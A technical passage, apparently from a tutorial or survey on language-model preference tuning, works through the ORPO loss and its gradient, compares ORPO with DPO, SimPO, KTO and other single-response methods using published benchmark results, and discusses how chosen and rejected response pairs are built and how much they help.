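Under x1, the two stories have average per-token log-probabilities of −1.00 and −1.10. For y1, p is 0.368 and the odds are 0.368/0.632, or 0.582. For y2, p is 0.333 and the odds are 0.499. The odds ratio is 1.166 and its logarithm is 0.154. Since σ(0.154) is 0.538, the penalty is 0.619. With λ at 0.1, the full loss is 1.000 + 0.062 = 1.062.

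DPO's loss was the same whether training raised the chosen story or lowered both stories, as long as the gap widened by the same amount. ORPO treats these two outcomes differently:

| | Before training (−100, −110) | Chosen response rises (−98, −114) | Chosen response falls (−104, −120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.040 |
| Odds-ratio penalty | 0.619 | 0.578 | 0.581 |
| ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 | 1.062 | 1.038 | 1.098 |
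| ORPO loss, λ = 1 | 1.619 | 1.558 | 1.621 |

The penalty alone hardly distinguishes the displaced outcome from the untrained model, so nearly all of the difference in loss comes from the SFT term. With λ at 0.1, the loss is clearly higher for the displaced outcome than for the untrained model. With λ at 1, the two losses are almost equal, so the protection against likelihood displacement is much weaker.

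### The gradient

The logarithm of the odds is log p − log(1 − p). The gradient of p is p × ∇ log p, so the gradient of −log(1 − p) is p/(1 − p) × ∇ log p. Adding the two parts gives

∇ log odds = ( 1 + p/(1 − p) ) × ∇ log p = ∇ log p / (1 − p)

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and with z = log OR this is −1/(1 + OR). The gradient of the penalty is therefore

∇ penalty = −1/(1 + OR) × [ ∇ log p(y_w | x) / (1 − p(y_w | x)) − ∇ log p(y_l | x) / (1 − p(y_l | x)) ]

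Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor 1/(1 + OR) works like the weight in DPO, shrinking towards zero as the odds increasingly favour the chosen response. Unlike the DPO weight, which depends on how far the probabilities have moved since training began, this factor depends on the probabilities themselves.

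The factors 1/(1 − p) have no counterpart in DPO. They are close to 1 when p is small and grow as p rises, reaching 10 at p = 0.9, so the more probable response gets the larger gradient weight. For the two stories the factors are 1.58 and 1.50. Multiplying each by 1/(1 + OR), which is 0.46, gives a weight of 0.73 for raising the average log-probability of y1 and 0.69 for lowering that of y2. Once training has raised p for the chosen story to 0.95, with the rejected story still at 0.333, the weights are 0.51 and 0.04, so the penalty mostly reinforces the chosen response.

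The first version of the paper explains these factors confusingly. It wrongly describes 1 − p in the denominator as amplifying the gradient when the probability is low, then correctly describes adaptation as speeding up as the likelihood of chosen responses increases. The published gradient also lacks a leading minus sign, because the derivation in the appendix starts from log σ instead of −log σ. Taken literally, this gradient would make training favour rejected responses. The missing sign does not affect the experiments, because the loss is correct and training software computes gradients from it.

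With λ at 0.1, the penalty's forces shrink to 0.073 and 0.069, while the SFT term pushes the chosen response up with a force of 1. At this setting, ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a slight push away from the rejected response. Hong and colleagues intended this, arguing that a minor penalty is enough.

### Odds ratio or probability ratio

A simpler penalty would use the ratio of the two probabilities, as DPO does when measuring change from the reference model. Hong and colleagues chose odds because they expected a probability ratio to suppress rejected responses too strongly when combined with SFT. To illustrate this, they drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between zero and one and calculated both ratios. The log odds ratio has a wider spread than the log probability ratio. For any two different probabilities it is further from zero, so a smaller gap between them is enough to lower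 the loss.

How much smaller depends on p. Suppose training aims for a margin of 2, at which the penalty is 0.127. If p is 0.9 for the chosen response, a probability ratio requires the rejected response to fall to 0.12, but an odds ratio requires it to fall only to 0.55. If p is 0.368 for the chosen response, as for the first-person story, the rejected response must fall to 0.050 or 0.073 respectively. At low probabilities the two ratios are nearly the same. This weakens the argument somewhat, because Hong and colleagues were most worried about models that have not yet adapted to the data, which tend to give it low probabilities. Random numbers spread evenly between zero and one include many more high values than such a model would produce.

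The team compared the two ratios more directly by training on UltraFeedback with each in turn, keeping all other settings the same. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. But settings that suit one loss may not suit the other, and a smaller weight on the probability ratio might also have prevented the rapid fall.

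### Training without a reference model

ORPO needs two forward passes per pair of responses, while DPO needs four because it also runs a reference model on each response. ORPO also needs no memory for a reference model, and developers can start from a pretrained model without a separate SFT stage.

Halving the forward passes does not halve the training computation, because most of it goes into updating the model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured the saving for their own method, SimPO, which also has no reference model. SimPO reduced running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers ran the reference model separately beforehand, though this is not standard practice.

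In exchange, ORPO gives up the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. According to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), the SFT term takes over this role by keeping the model close to the training data. Unlike a reference model, which preserves the starting model's habits, good or bad, the SFT term pulls the model towards the chosen responses, so their quality matters more. ORPO is also not derived from the RLHF objective, so it lacks the guarantee that a perfect solution maximises a reward. It has no partition function either, which matters for Instructional ORPO (I-ORPO), a variant that replaces the rejected response with a corrupted instruction.

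One advantage of ORPO is that its loss reflects which response in a pair the model finds more probable. In the earlier example of a badly ordered pair, DPO's loss fell although the rejected response remained more probable. With the same final log-probabilities (−108 for the chosen response and −104 for the rejected one) and 100 tokens in each, ORPO's penalty is 0.724, above the 0.693 of an evenly matched pair.

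λ sets the balance between the two terms. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with three values of λ. At 0.1, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses stayed close together, and the rejected responses did not become less probable. At 0.5, the probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell. At 1.0, both probabilities fell while the gap widened, so the SFT term did not prevent likelihood displacement. On MT-Bench, the model trained at 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better in humanities, role play and STEM. For OPT-350M, a λ of 1.0 raised the probability of the chosen responses about as much as plain SFT did, and lowered that of the rejected ones. A suitable λ therefore depends on the model and data.

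### The original results

Hong and colleagues trained three larger models on UltraFeedback and tested them on both versions of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The opponent is an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in version 1 and a GPT-4 model in version 2. The team took the scores marked with an asterisk from the public leaderboard:

| Model | Size | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
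|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 + SFT | 2.7B | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2 + SFT + DPO | 2.7B | 50.63% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2 + ORPO | 2.7B | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama-2 Chat* | 7B | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama-2 Chat* | 13B | 81.09% | 7.70% |
| Llama-2 + ORPO | 7B | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr-β* | 7B | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 7B | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 7B | 91.41% | 12.20% |

Llama-2 Chat is Meta's RLHF version of Llama-2, and Zephyr-β is a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT and DPO. Mistral-ORPO-β differs from Mistral-ORPO-α only in that it was trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The values of λ were 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral.

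A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 trained with ORPO on one public dataset did about as well as Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model on version 1 and somewhat better on version 2. The best ORPO model leads Zephyr-β by 1.2 points on version 2, but each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the two are nearly tied, which is still a good result for a simpler procedure.

The direct comparison with DPO is much less convincing. DPO raised Phi-2 from 0.11% to only 0.78% on version 2, and the team reports that Llama-2 produced output that could not be evaluated after both SFT and SFT + DPO. They take this as support for ORPO, but Llama-2's SFT model was already broken before DPO began, so DPO alone cannot be at fault. The team also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10^−6 for DPO, five times the highest value that Meng and colleagues tried when they tuned DPO on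 models of similar size. The SFT baselines had one pass over the data, while the ORPO runs for Phi-2 and Llama-2 had up to ten, from which the team kept the best version. Zephyr-β also shows that DPO can work well on a model of this size.

The team compared the methods more systematically on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. ORPO beat SFT in 69% to 84% of comparisons and PPO in 66% to 86%. Its record against DPO depended on size:

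| ORPO's win rate against DPO | 125M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 41.7% | 49.4% | 70.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 48.8% | 50.5% | 57.8% |

Hong and colleagues saw a trend in favour of ORPO as models grow. Three small models are limited evidence for a trend, and the Phi-2 result they cite for it comes from one of the weak baselines.

They also measured diversity by sampling five answers to each of 160 questions. ORPO's answers to the same question were more alike than DPO's, and its answers to different questions were more distinct than DPO's. They concluded that ORPO gives high probability to a narrower set of answers and tailors them more closely to the instruction. One of the two DPO models in this comparison was the Llama-2 model with unusable output, so the difference may be due more to that model than to DPO.

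### Comparisons with tuned baselines

Later researchers tested ORPO against better versions of DPO. Meng and colleagues did so while introducing SimPO. Unlike ORPO, SimPO has no SFT term, and it compares log-probabilities instead of odds:

SimPO loss = −log σ( β × log p(y_w | x) − β × log p(y_l | x) − γ )

The number γ is a target margin. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the two stories have a scaled gap of 0.2, which is 0.8 short of the target, and the loss is 1.17. The loss would fall to 0.693 if the gap between the per-token averages grew from 0.1 to 0.5.

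Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the base settings they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves, and in the instruct settings they started from the developers' chat models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions:

| Setting | Benchmark | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
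|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral base | Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Mistral instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 base | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 base | Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
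| Llama 3 instruct | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 25.8 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

ORPO improved on the SFT model every time but beat DPO on only one of the eight scores. Without the length correction, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in the Mistral base setting were 12.2% for ORPO and 12.5% for DPO. ORPO's win rate was in line with Hong and colleagues' best result. The original ORPO score was therefore sound, and its large lead over DPO came from the weak baselines.

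SimPO's own lead deserves some caution because its inventors, Meng and colleagues, ran the test, but they had no obvious reason to favour DPO over ORPO. They may still have put ORPO at a disadvantage by trying learning rates only up to 10^−6 for every method, whereas Hong and colleagues used 8 × 10^−6. Meng and colleagues also started ORPO from SFT models instead of pretrained ones, though they report that this gave better results. ORPO did have an advantage on GSM8K, the mathematics test, where almost every other method made the model worse in at least one setting. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ORPO's SFT term.

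Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, asked whether ORPO's single stage is a benefit at all. They pointed out that the odds-ratio penalty already contains an SFT term. It can be rewritten as

penalty = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log( p_w × (1 − p_l) + p_l × (1 − p_w) )

where p_w and p_l are the values of p for the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the SFT loss, although the last one cancels part of its effect. For the two stories, the upward force on y1 is 0.73 instead of 1. The team therefore moved SFT into a stage of its own and trained on the penalty alone afterwards. They also multiplied the log odds by a constant β, as DPO does with its log ratios, so that they could tune how far apart the odds have to move.

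Both changes improved ORPO. In experiments with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, every method then performed about as well as DPO or worse. Using odds instead of DPO's log ratio made little difference. It mattered more whether the loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO and ORPO do, or scores each one separately. The SFT stage that ORPO was meant to eliminate also needed little data. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5% to 10% of the SFT data, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations.

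DPO also outperformed ORPO in other comparisons. *PORT* (2024) tested several methods on GSM8K, using solutions with altered digits as rejected responses. After extensive tuning, DPO solved 58.9% of the problems and ORPO 55.4%. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of Llama 3 models, two reward models scored DPO's responses above ORPO's. ORPO also trailed DPO on 12 of 16 scores in the study that introduced IOPO, a method that compares instructions as well as responses.

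### Where ORPO has done well

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, found that ORPO did best at training a model to use a fact corrected in one language when answering in another, such as answering in Chinese after a correction in English. They first fine-tuned the model on this task, then ran preference tuning with the right answer in the target language as the chosen response and flawed outputs, such as answers in the wrong language, as rejected ones. ORPO raised the average score from 83.41 to 86.41, compared with 85.78 for CPO and 85.17 for KTO. DPO lowered the score. The paper gives DPO's average as 83.26, but the four scores behind it average 81.77.

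Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO failed because it has no SFT term. ORPO and CPO both have one and improved the model, which supports this explanation. But KTO also improved the model without an SFT term, so the missing term cannot be the whole explanation. The task suits ORPO because each question has a definite right answer, which the SFT term trains the model to produce. ORPO still worked best as a second stage, after fine-tuning. For corrections made in English, the model scored 77.14 after the ORPO stage alone, 88.05 after fine-tuning alone and 91.04 after both. The two stages used different data, so this is not a clean test of one stage against two.

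In *ORPO-Distill*, Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025) used ORPO to transfer reasoning skills from a 7-billion-parameter teacher model to students with 1.1 and 1.8 billion parameters. The chosen responses were the teacher's correct worked answers, and the rejected ones were the student's own wrong answers. They set λ to 1 to steer the student firmly away from its errors. They also compared ORPO with plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which shows how much the negative examples add. ORPO raised average accuracy on five sets of questions from 37.6% to 41.4% for the smaller student and from 48.7% to 53.9% for the larger one. Refreshing half of the wrong answers as the student improved raised accuracy further, to 43.2% and 55.8%.

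The source of the negative examples made a large difference. On a set of medical questions, the larger student reached 49.3% when the rejected answers were its own mistakes and 41.7% when they were the teacher's. Singh and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results show that adding a penalty to SFT helps, but not that the odds ratio is the best penalty to use.

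## Why these methods need pairs, and where the pairs come from

DPO and ORPO both train on a chosen and a rejected response to the same instruction. DPO needs two responses because its reward scale shifts from one instruction to the next. ORPO needs a rejected response because without one it amounts to supervised fine-tuning. Other methods learn from single responses labelled good or bad and use a substitute for the missing one. Developers can also make pairs without anyone judging them, by editing a response to make it better or worse.

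### The argument for pairs

Comparisons show only the differences between rewards, and DPO's implicit reward is likewise informative only as a difference. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in an optimal model, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β × log Z(x). This shift depends on the instruction, so it cancels only when both responses answer the same instruction. DPO can therefore use a label on a pair, but a label on a single response does not determine what that response's implicit reward should be.

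An invented example shows how large the shift can be. Suppose that β is 1 and that every response has a reward of either 3 (good) or 1 (bad). The reference model finds some instructions easier than others, so the share of good responses varies. An optimal model would have these implicit rewards:

| Share of the reference model's responses that are good | log Z(x) | Implicit reward of a good response | Implicit reward of a bad response |
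|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.99 | 0.01 | −1.99 |
| 50% | 2.43 | 0.57 | −1.43 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.94 | −0.06 |

The gap within each row is 2, the true difference in reward. Comparing numbers across rows is not very informative, because a good response to the easiest instruction and a bad response to the hardest are only 0.07 apart.

Zero still separates good responses from bad ones here, because the implicit reward is positive whenever the true reward exceeds β × log Z(x), a kind of average reward for the reference model's responses to that instruction. A label on a single response would therefore suit DPO if it meant "better than this model's usual answer to this instruction". But a person who approves of a response may only mean that it is acceptable. If the responses to an instruction had rewards of 5 and 3 and people approved of them all, the optimal model would still have a negative implicit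 reward for those with a reward of 3.

ORPO has no Z(x), but it still needs the rejected response as a source of negative information. If a fixed number replaced the rejected response's odds, the penalty would only raise the probability of the chosen response, which the SFT term already does. The formula does not require both odds to be computed from the same instruction, and Instructional ORPO relies on this.

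Lowering the probability of bad responses without comparing them with anything is unworkable because it makes a model collapse. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Whether training raises or lowers a token's probability p, the gradient with respect to its logit has a magnitude of 1 − p. The push therefore weakens as SFT raises p but grows as training lowers it, from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. In DPO and ORPO, the fading weight on each pair restrains this push.

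### Scoring one response at a time

These arguments apply to particular loss functions, and preference tuning in general does not need pairs. The best-known method that works without them is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which Ethayarajh and colleagues based on prospect theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed this theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point and give more weight to losses than to gains.

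KTO needs only a label that marks a response as good or bad. With r̂ for the implicit reward and z for the reference point, the loss on one response is

KTO loss on a good response = λ_D × (1 − σ(r̂ − z))

KTO loss on a bad response = λ_U × (1 − σ(z − r̂))

The constants λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable responses, and the reference point z replaces the second response. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes z as β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, averaged over all the instructions in the dataset. KTO thus trains the model to raise the probability of a good response, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the average for its own responses, and to push the factor for a bad response below that average.

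In the lighthouse example, suppose both constants are 1. Both stories start with a loss of 0.5. If training moves y1 from −100 to −98 and y2 from −110 to −114, and z is 0.1, the loss on y1 falls to 0.475 and the loss on y2 falls to 0.378. In the displaced outcome, where both stories become less probable, the loss on y1 rises to 0.622 and the loss on y2 falls to 0.250. KTO therefore penalizes the drop in the first-person story's probability, although the sum of the two losses still falls from 1 to 0.872.

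KTO does not solve the problem of Z(x), because an average over all instructions cannot correct for a shift that differs between them. It raises the probability of a good answer to an easy instruction even if the optimal model would leave that probability unchanged. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, which is that whether a response is desirable depends on the model. A response that would improve a weak model may be worse than what a strong model already writes, and raising its probability would then make the strong model worse.

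Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless reported that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters when they split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. In a cruder experiment, they gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on these with a simplified, offline version of PPO. This did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, though it was sensitive to its settings.

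Mao and colleagues proposed another loss for single responses, the bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss. It removes the runaway effect by changing the gradient for each token. Let p be the token's current probability and p_ref its probability under the reference model. When p is above p_ref, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the logit is 1 − p, as in SFT. When p is below p_ref, it is p × (1 − p_ref)/p_ref. At the start of training p equals p_ref, so both formulas give the same value, and the magnitude shrinks towards zero as p moves away from p_ref in either direction. For a token with a p_ref of 0.4, the magnitude starts at 0.6. If the token belongs to a bad response and its probability falls to 0.1, the magnitude is 0.15, where the ordinary loss would give 0.9. BNF uses p_ref in place of the second response and has no β to tune.

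The team compared BNF with other methods on Arena-Hard, with a correction for length, and on the mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 |
| KTO | 45.4 | 78.8 | 27.8 | 42.6 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 |

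KTO improved Arena-Hard scores less than DPO did, but it didn't hurt performance in mathematics. BNF scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard with one model and lower with the other. These results don't suggest that a loss has to compare two responses to work.

BNF was trained on complete pairs in that comparison, so Mao and colleagues also removed one response at random from some or all of the pairs. With no complete pairs, Llama 3 scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard and kept about three quarters of the full improvement. With a quarter of the pairs complete it scored 51.5, and with half of them 53.5. These figures may understate how well BNF works without pairs, because removing one response from every pair also halves the training data. On GSM8K the model did better without any complete pairs (80.1) than with all of them (77.0).

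### Learning from bad responses alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, went further and trained models on bad examples only. Their method, PMPO, starts from an imaginary dataset that contains everything the reference model would write, with the bad responses taken out. SFT on this dataset would teach the model to write only good responses. The good responses are all the responses minus the bad ones, so the same training signal comes from raising the probability of everything the reference model writes and lowering that of the bad responses. Raising the probability of everything the reference model writes is equivalent to reducing the KL divergence from the reference model to the model in training. The full method maximises

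α × average log π_θ(good responses) − (1 − α) × average log π_θ(bad responses) − β × KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The model learns only from good responses when α is 1, and only from bad ones when α is 0. The KL term reverses the order of the two models in the RLHF penalty. It becomes large when the trained model stops producing text that the reference model would write, as happens in a collapse.

In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, training on bad examples alone quickly collapsed without the KL term but worked when β was above 1. The clearest gain came in a robotics task in which an arm stacks objects. Imitating all the recorded attempts earned an average reward of 24. Adding only the labels for good actions raised it to 26, adding only those for bad actions raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The team had deliberately built a dataset with many bad attempts,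 so the difference would probably be smaller on datasets with fewer of them.

For language, the team trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and a reward model ranked them, with the top two labelled good and the bottom two bad. The model improved when trained only on bad responses, provided that β was large. Training on both kinds was faster, and the results were competitive with DPO. Although the loss did not require pairs, the labels still came from comparing responses to the same prompt.

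Distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O) replaces the chosen response with responses that nobody has judged. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, developed it to make models less harmful, after finding that many of the preferred responses in safety datasets were themselves toxic. They kept only the responses that people had labelled as bad and had the model write 11 responses of its own to each prompt. In a slightly simplified form with a single reference model, the loss is

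D2O loss = −log σ( β × average log ratio of the model's own responses − α × log ratio of the bad response )

where each log ratio is log(π_θ/π_ref). The team set α and β to the same value, 0.1. In that case Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. D2O is still a comparison under one instruction, but it needs no judged better response.

The team trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts and used a reward model to measure harmfulness. GPT-4 compared the trained models with the original Alpaca, and since ties did not count as wins, a win rate below 50% does not necessarily mean that a model got worse:

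| Method and data | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | – |
| Lowering the probability of bad responses only | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| DPO, pairs labelled by people | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| DPO, pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | 45.5% |
| DPO, bad responses labelled by people, good ones written by the model | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 61.8% |

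D2O also beat DPO trained on the full dataset, which had 23 times as many human labels. Both D2O and DPO on human-labelled pairs made the model somewhat less helpful than the original Alpaca.

The model generated its own responses with added instructions to behave morally, so they were not an entirely neutral baseline. Without these instructions, D2O's harmfulness score was 1.09, hardly better than the original model's, and its win rate was 21.8%. Much of the information about what a good response looks like therefore came from the added instructions.

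The four methods replace the second response as follows:

| Method | Labels | Replacement for the second response |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Good or bad | The model's average drift from the reference model |
| BNF | Good or bad | The reference model's probability for each token |
| PMPO | Good, bad or both | Everything the reference model would write |
| D2O | Bad | The average of the model's own responses |

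DPO needs a reference model. ORPO does not have one, so it has no baseline to use if the rejected response is missing.

### Pairs without human judges

Most developers still use pairs, but an AI judge often labels them. In UltraFeedback, which many of the experiments described so far used, GPT-4 scored four responses, mostly from different models, to each of about 64,000 prompts. For the datasets that Mao and colleagues used, a model wrote five responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In the Alpaca experiment, labels from GPT-3.5 gave a higher win rate than human labels but a slightly worse harmfulness score.

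A judge can only choose between the responses it receives. These may be equally good, or they may differ in length, tone and structure as well as quality, so the model has to learn which differences matter. To address this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), which creates pairs by revising responses. The model in training answers a prompt, and a stronger model improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision is used as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In one example, the revision corrected the number of restaurants in an answer about Paris and left most of the text unchanged.

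The team trained Llama 3 8B on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge or reviser. They tested the models on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. As well as DPO they used a loss of their own, APO-zero:

APO-zero loss = σ(r̂(x, y_l)) − σ(r̂(x, y_w))

Whereas DPO considers only the difference between the two implicit rewards, APO-zero explicitly pushes the chosen response's reward above zero and the rejected one's below it. The table gives the largest improvement during training, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of the test:

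| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, own responses | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 |
| Judge, other models' responses | Various models | Various models | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama 3 8B | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 |
| Stronger model preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama 3 8B | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |

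CLAIR with APO-zero gave the best result on both versions, with a large lead on one but only 0.6 points on the other. With DPO, judged pairs of the model's own responses did better than CLAIR on both versions. They also did better on AlpacaEval 2. The team chose the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on the test itself, which inflates all of these figures, but CLAIR with APO-zero also had the highest average across checkpoints on both versions. Revised pairs can therefore be at least as useful as judged ones, depending on the loss.

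Another way to avoid judging responses is to make a good one worse. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) took the chosen responses in UltraFeedback and had the model in training rewrite them to include one of three kinds of error: factual or calculation errors, faulty logic, or invented information. They then trained with KTO on the original and corrupted responses, and compared this with using one of UltraFeedback's ordinary lower-scored responses as the bad example. With the corrupted responses, the average over seven scores rose from 64.3 to 70.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.3 to 60.9 for Llama 3 8B. With the ordinary lower-scored responses, the averages were 65.7 and 58.4.

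Much of this improvement was in truthfulness. Two of the seven scores come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods, and training against deliberately false answers is close to practice for that test. Llama 3's accuracy on it rose from 36.2% to 55.0%, but its scores fell on both mathematics tests and on a reasoning test. The average of its five scores outside TruthfulQA fell from 62.6 to 61.0. Qwen2.5-7B improved more broadly, and its score on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose from 47.2 to 56.5.

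Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, which scored 69.4 with corrupted responses as the rejected ones and 64.8 with ordinary responses. Changing the rejected responses therefore made much more difference than replacing DPO with KTO.

A cheaper source is the output of weaker models. SFT on responses worse than a model's own is often pointless, but a preference pair also contains the difference between its two responses. The delta learning hypothesis, which researchers named in 2025, is that the gap in quality between two weak responses can improve a model that is already better than both. Results from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer some support. In their dataset of other models' responses, about 80% of the chosen ones came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B. Averaged over training, SFT on the chosen responses changed the two MixEval-Hard scores by −1.63 and +0.42 points.

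The team obtained +0.64 and +3.52 points from the same data with APO-down, a loss that lowers the probability of both responses, but the rejected one's more. This loss makes sense when even the chosen response is worse than what the model would normally write. DPO also did better than SFT on this data, with averages of −0.74 and +2.85. Weak pairs can help a stronger model, but the gains here were modest and depended on which version of the test the team used.

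### Useful rejected responses

A rejected response should differ from the chosen one in ways that matter and in few others. The clearest evidence comes from a dataset whose chosen responses were GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The same strong model wrote the CLAIR revisions, and Llama 3 8B again wrote the rejected responses, yet training on these pairs made the model worse with both DPO and APO-zero. SFT on the chosen answers alone improved the model by up to 2.45 and 5.05 points, so the answers themselves were not the problem. GPT-4 Turbo writes differently from Llama 3 in many ways, and a model can lower a loss that compares the two by learning any of these differences, whether or not they make an answer better.

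Closeness only helps so much, though. CLAIR pairs shared only slightly more of their tokens on average than judged pairs of the model's own responses did (43% against 39%). DPO also has trouble with pairs whose responses are very similar. Mao and colleagues give the example of two solutions that differ only in that one says 3 + 5 = 8 and the other 3 + 5 = 7. Even if the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, the responses differ in log-probability by only 2.8. (The paper gives 1.2, which is the same gap in base-10 logarithms.) If the two digits started out equally probable, the margin at a β of 0.1 is 0.28 and the pair's weight is still 0.43, so DPO keeps training hard on a pair that the model has already learned.

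This helps explain why CLAIR needed APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO at first raised the implicit rewards and then lowered them for the rest of training, much as APO-down does. Lowering them is a poor fit for revisions that are better than the model's usual output. Likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues traced to pairs that the model represents similarly, may also contribute. ORPO's SFT term also explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, so ORPO might suit closely matched pairs better than DPO does, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test it.

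How bad the rejected response should be is a separate matter from how close it is. Rao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to insert errors of four levels of severity, without specifying the kind of error, and had a larger model rate the results:

| Rejected responses | Rating | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UltraFeedback responses | 6.87 | 65.7 |
| Minor errors | 7.30 | 66.4 |
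| Moderate errors | 7.05 | 67.4 |
| Major errors | 6.51 | 68.5 |
| Critical errors (almost entirely wrong) | 3.46 | 64.4 |

The untrained model scored 64.3, so almost entirely wrong responses taught it next to nothing overall, probably because it was already very unlikely to write them. Responses with minor errors were hardly worse than the originals, which left less to learn. Responses with minor and moderate errors were still more useful than the ordinary rejected responses, even though the larger model rated them more highly. A response makes a better negative example when it is mostly sound and has a recognisable fault than when it is merely low in quality.

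Specific faults also worked better than arbitrary ones. A mixture of invented information, faulty logic and factual errors scored 70.2, against 68.5 for major errors of no particular kind. Invented information alone raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 42.4% to 60.8%, more than faulty logic or factual errors did. A mixture of faulty logic and factual errors raised the GSM8K score the most, from 72.5 to 79.8.

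The evidence on who should write the rejected response is mixed. Pairs of Llama 3's own responses were more useful than pairs from other models, but the other models' chosen responses were also weaker, so authorship may not be the reason. In the reasoning experiments of Singh and colleagues, a student model learned much more from its own mistakes than from its teacher's. For inserted errors, skill at writing them mattered more than authorship. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 70.2 when it corrupted the responses itself, 71.0 with errors from a 72-billion-parameter model, and 66.4 with errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A model's own mistakes are useful because it is likely to repeat them, but a capable editor can imitate such mistakes. The pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer did harm even though every rejected response was the model's own.

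### Wrongly labelled pairs

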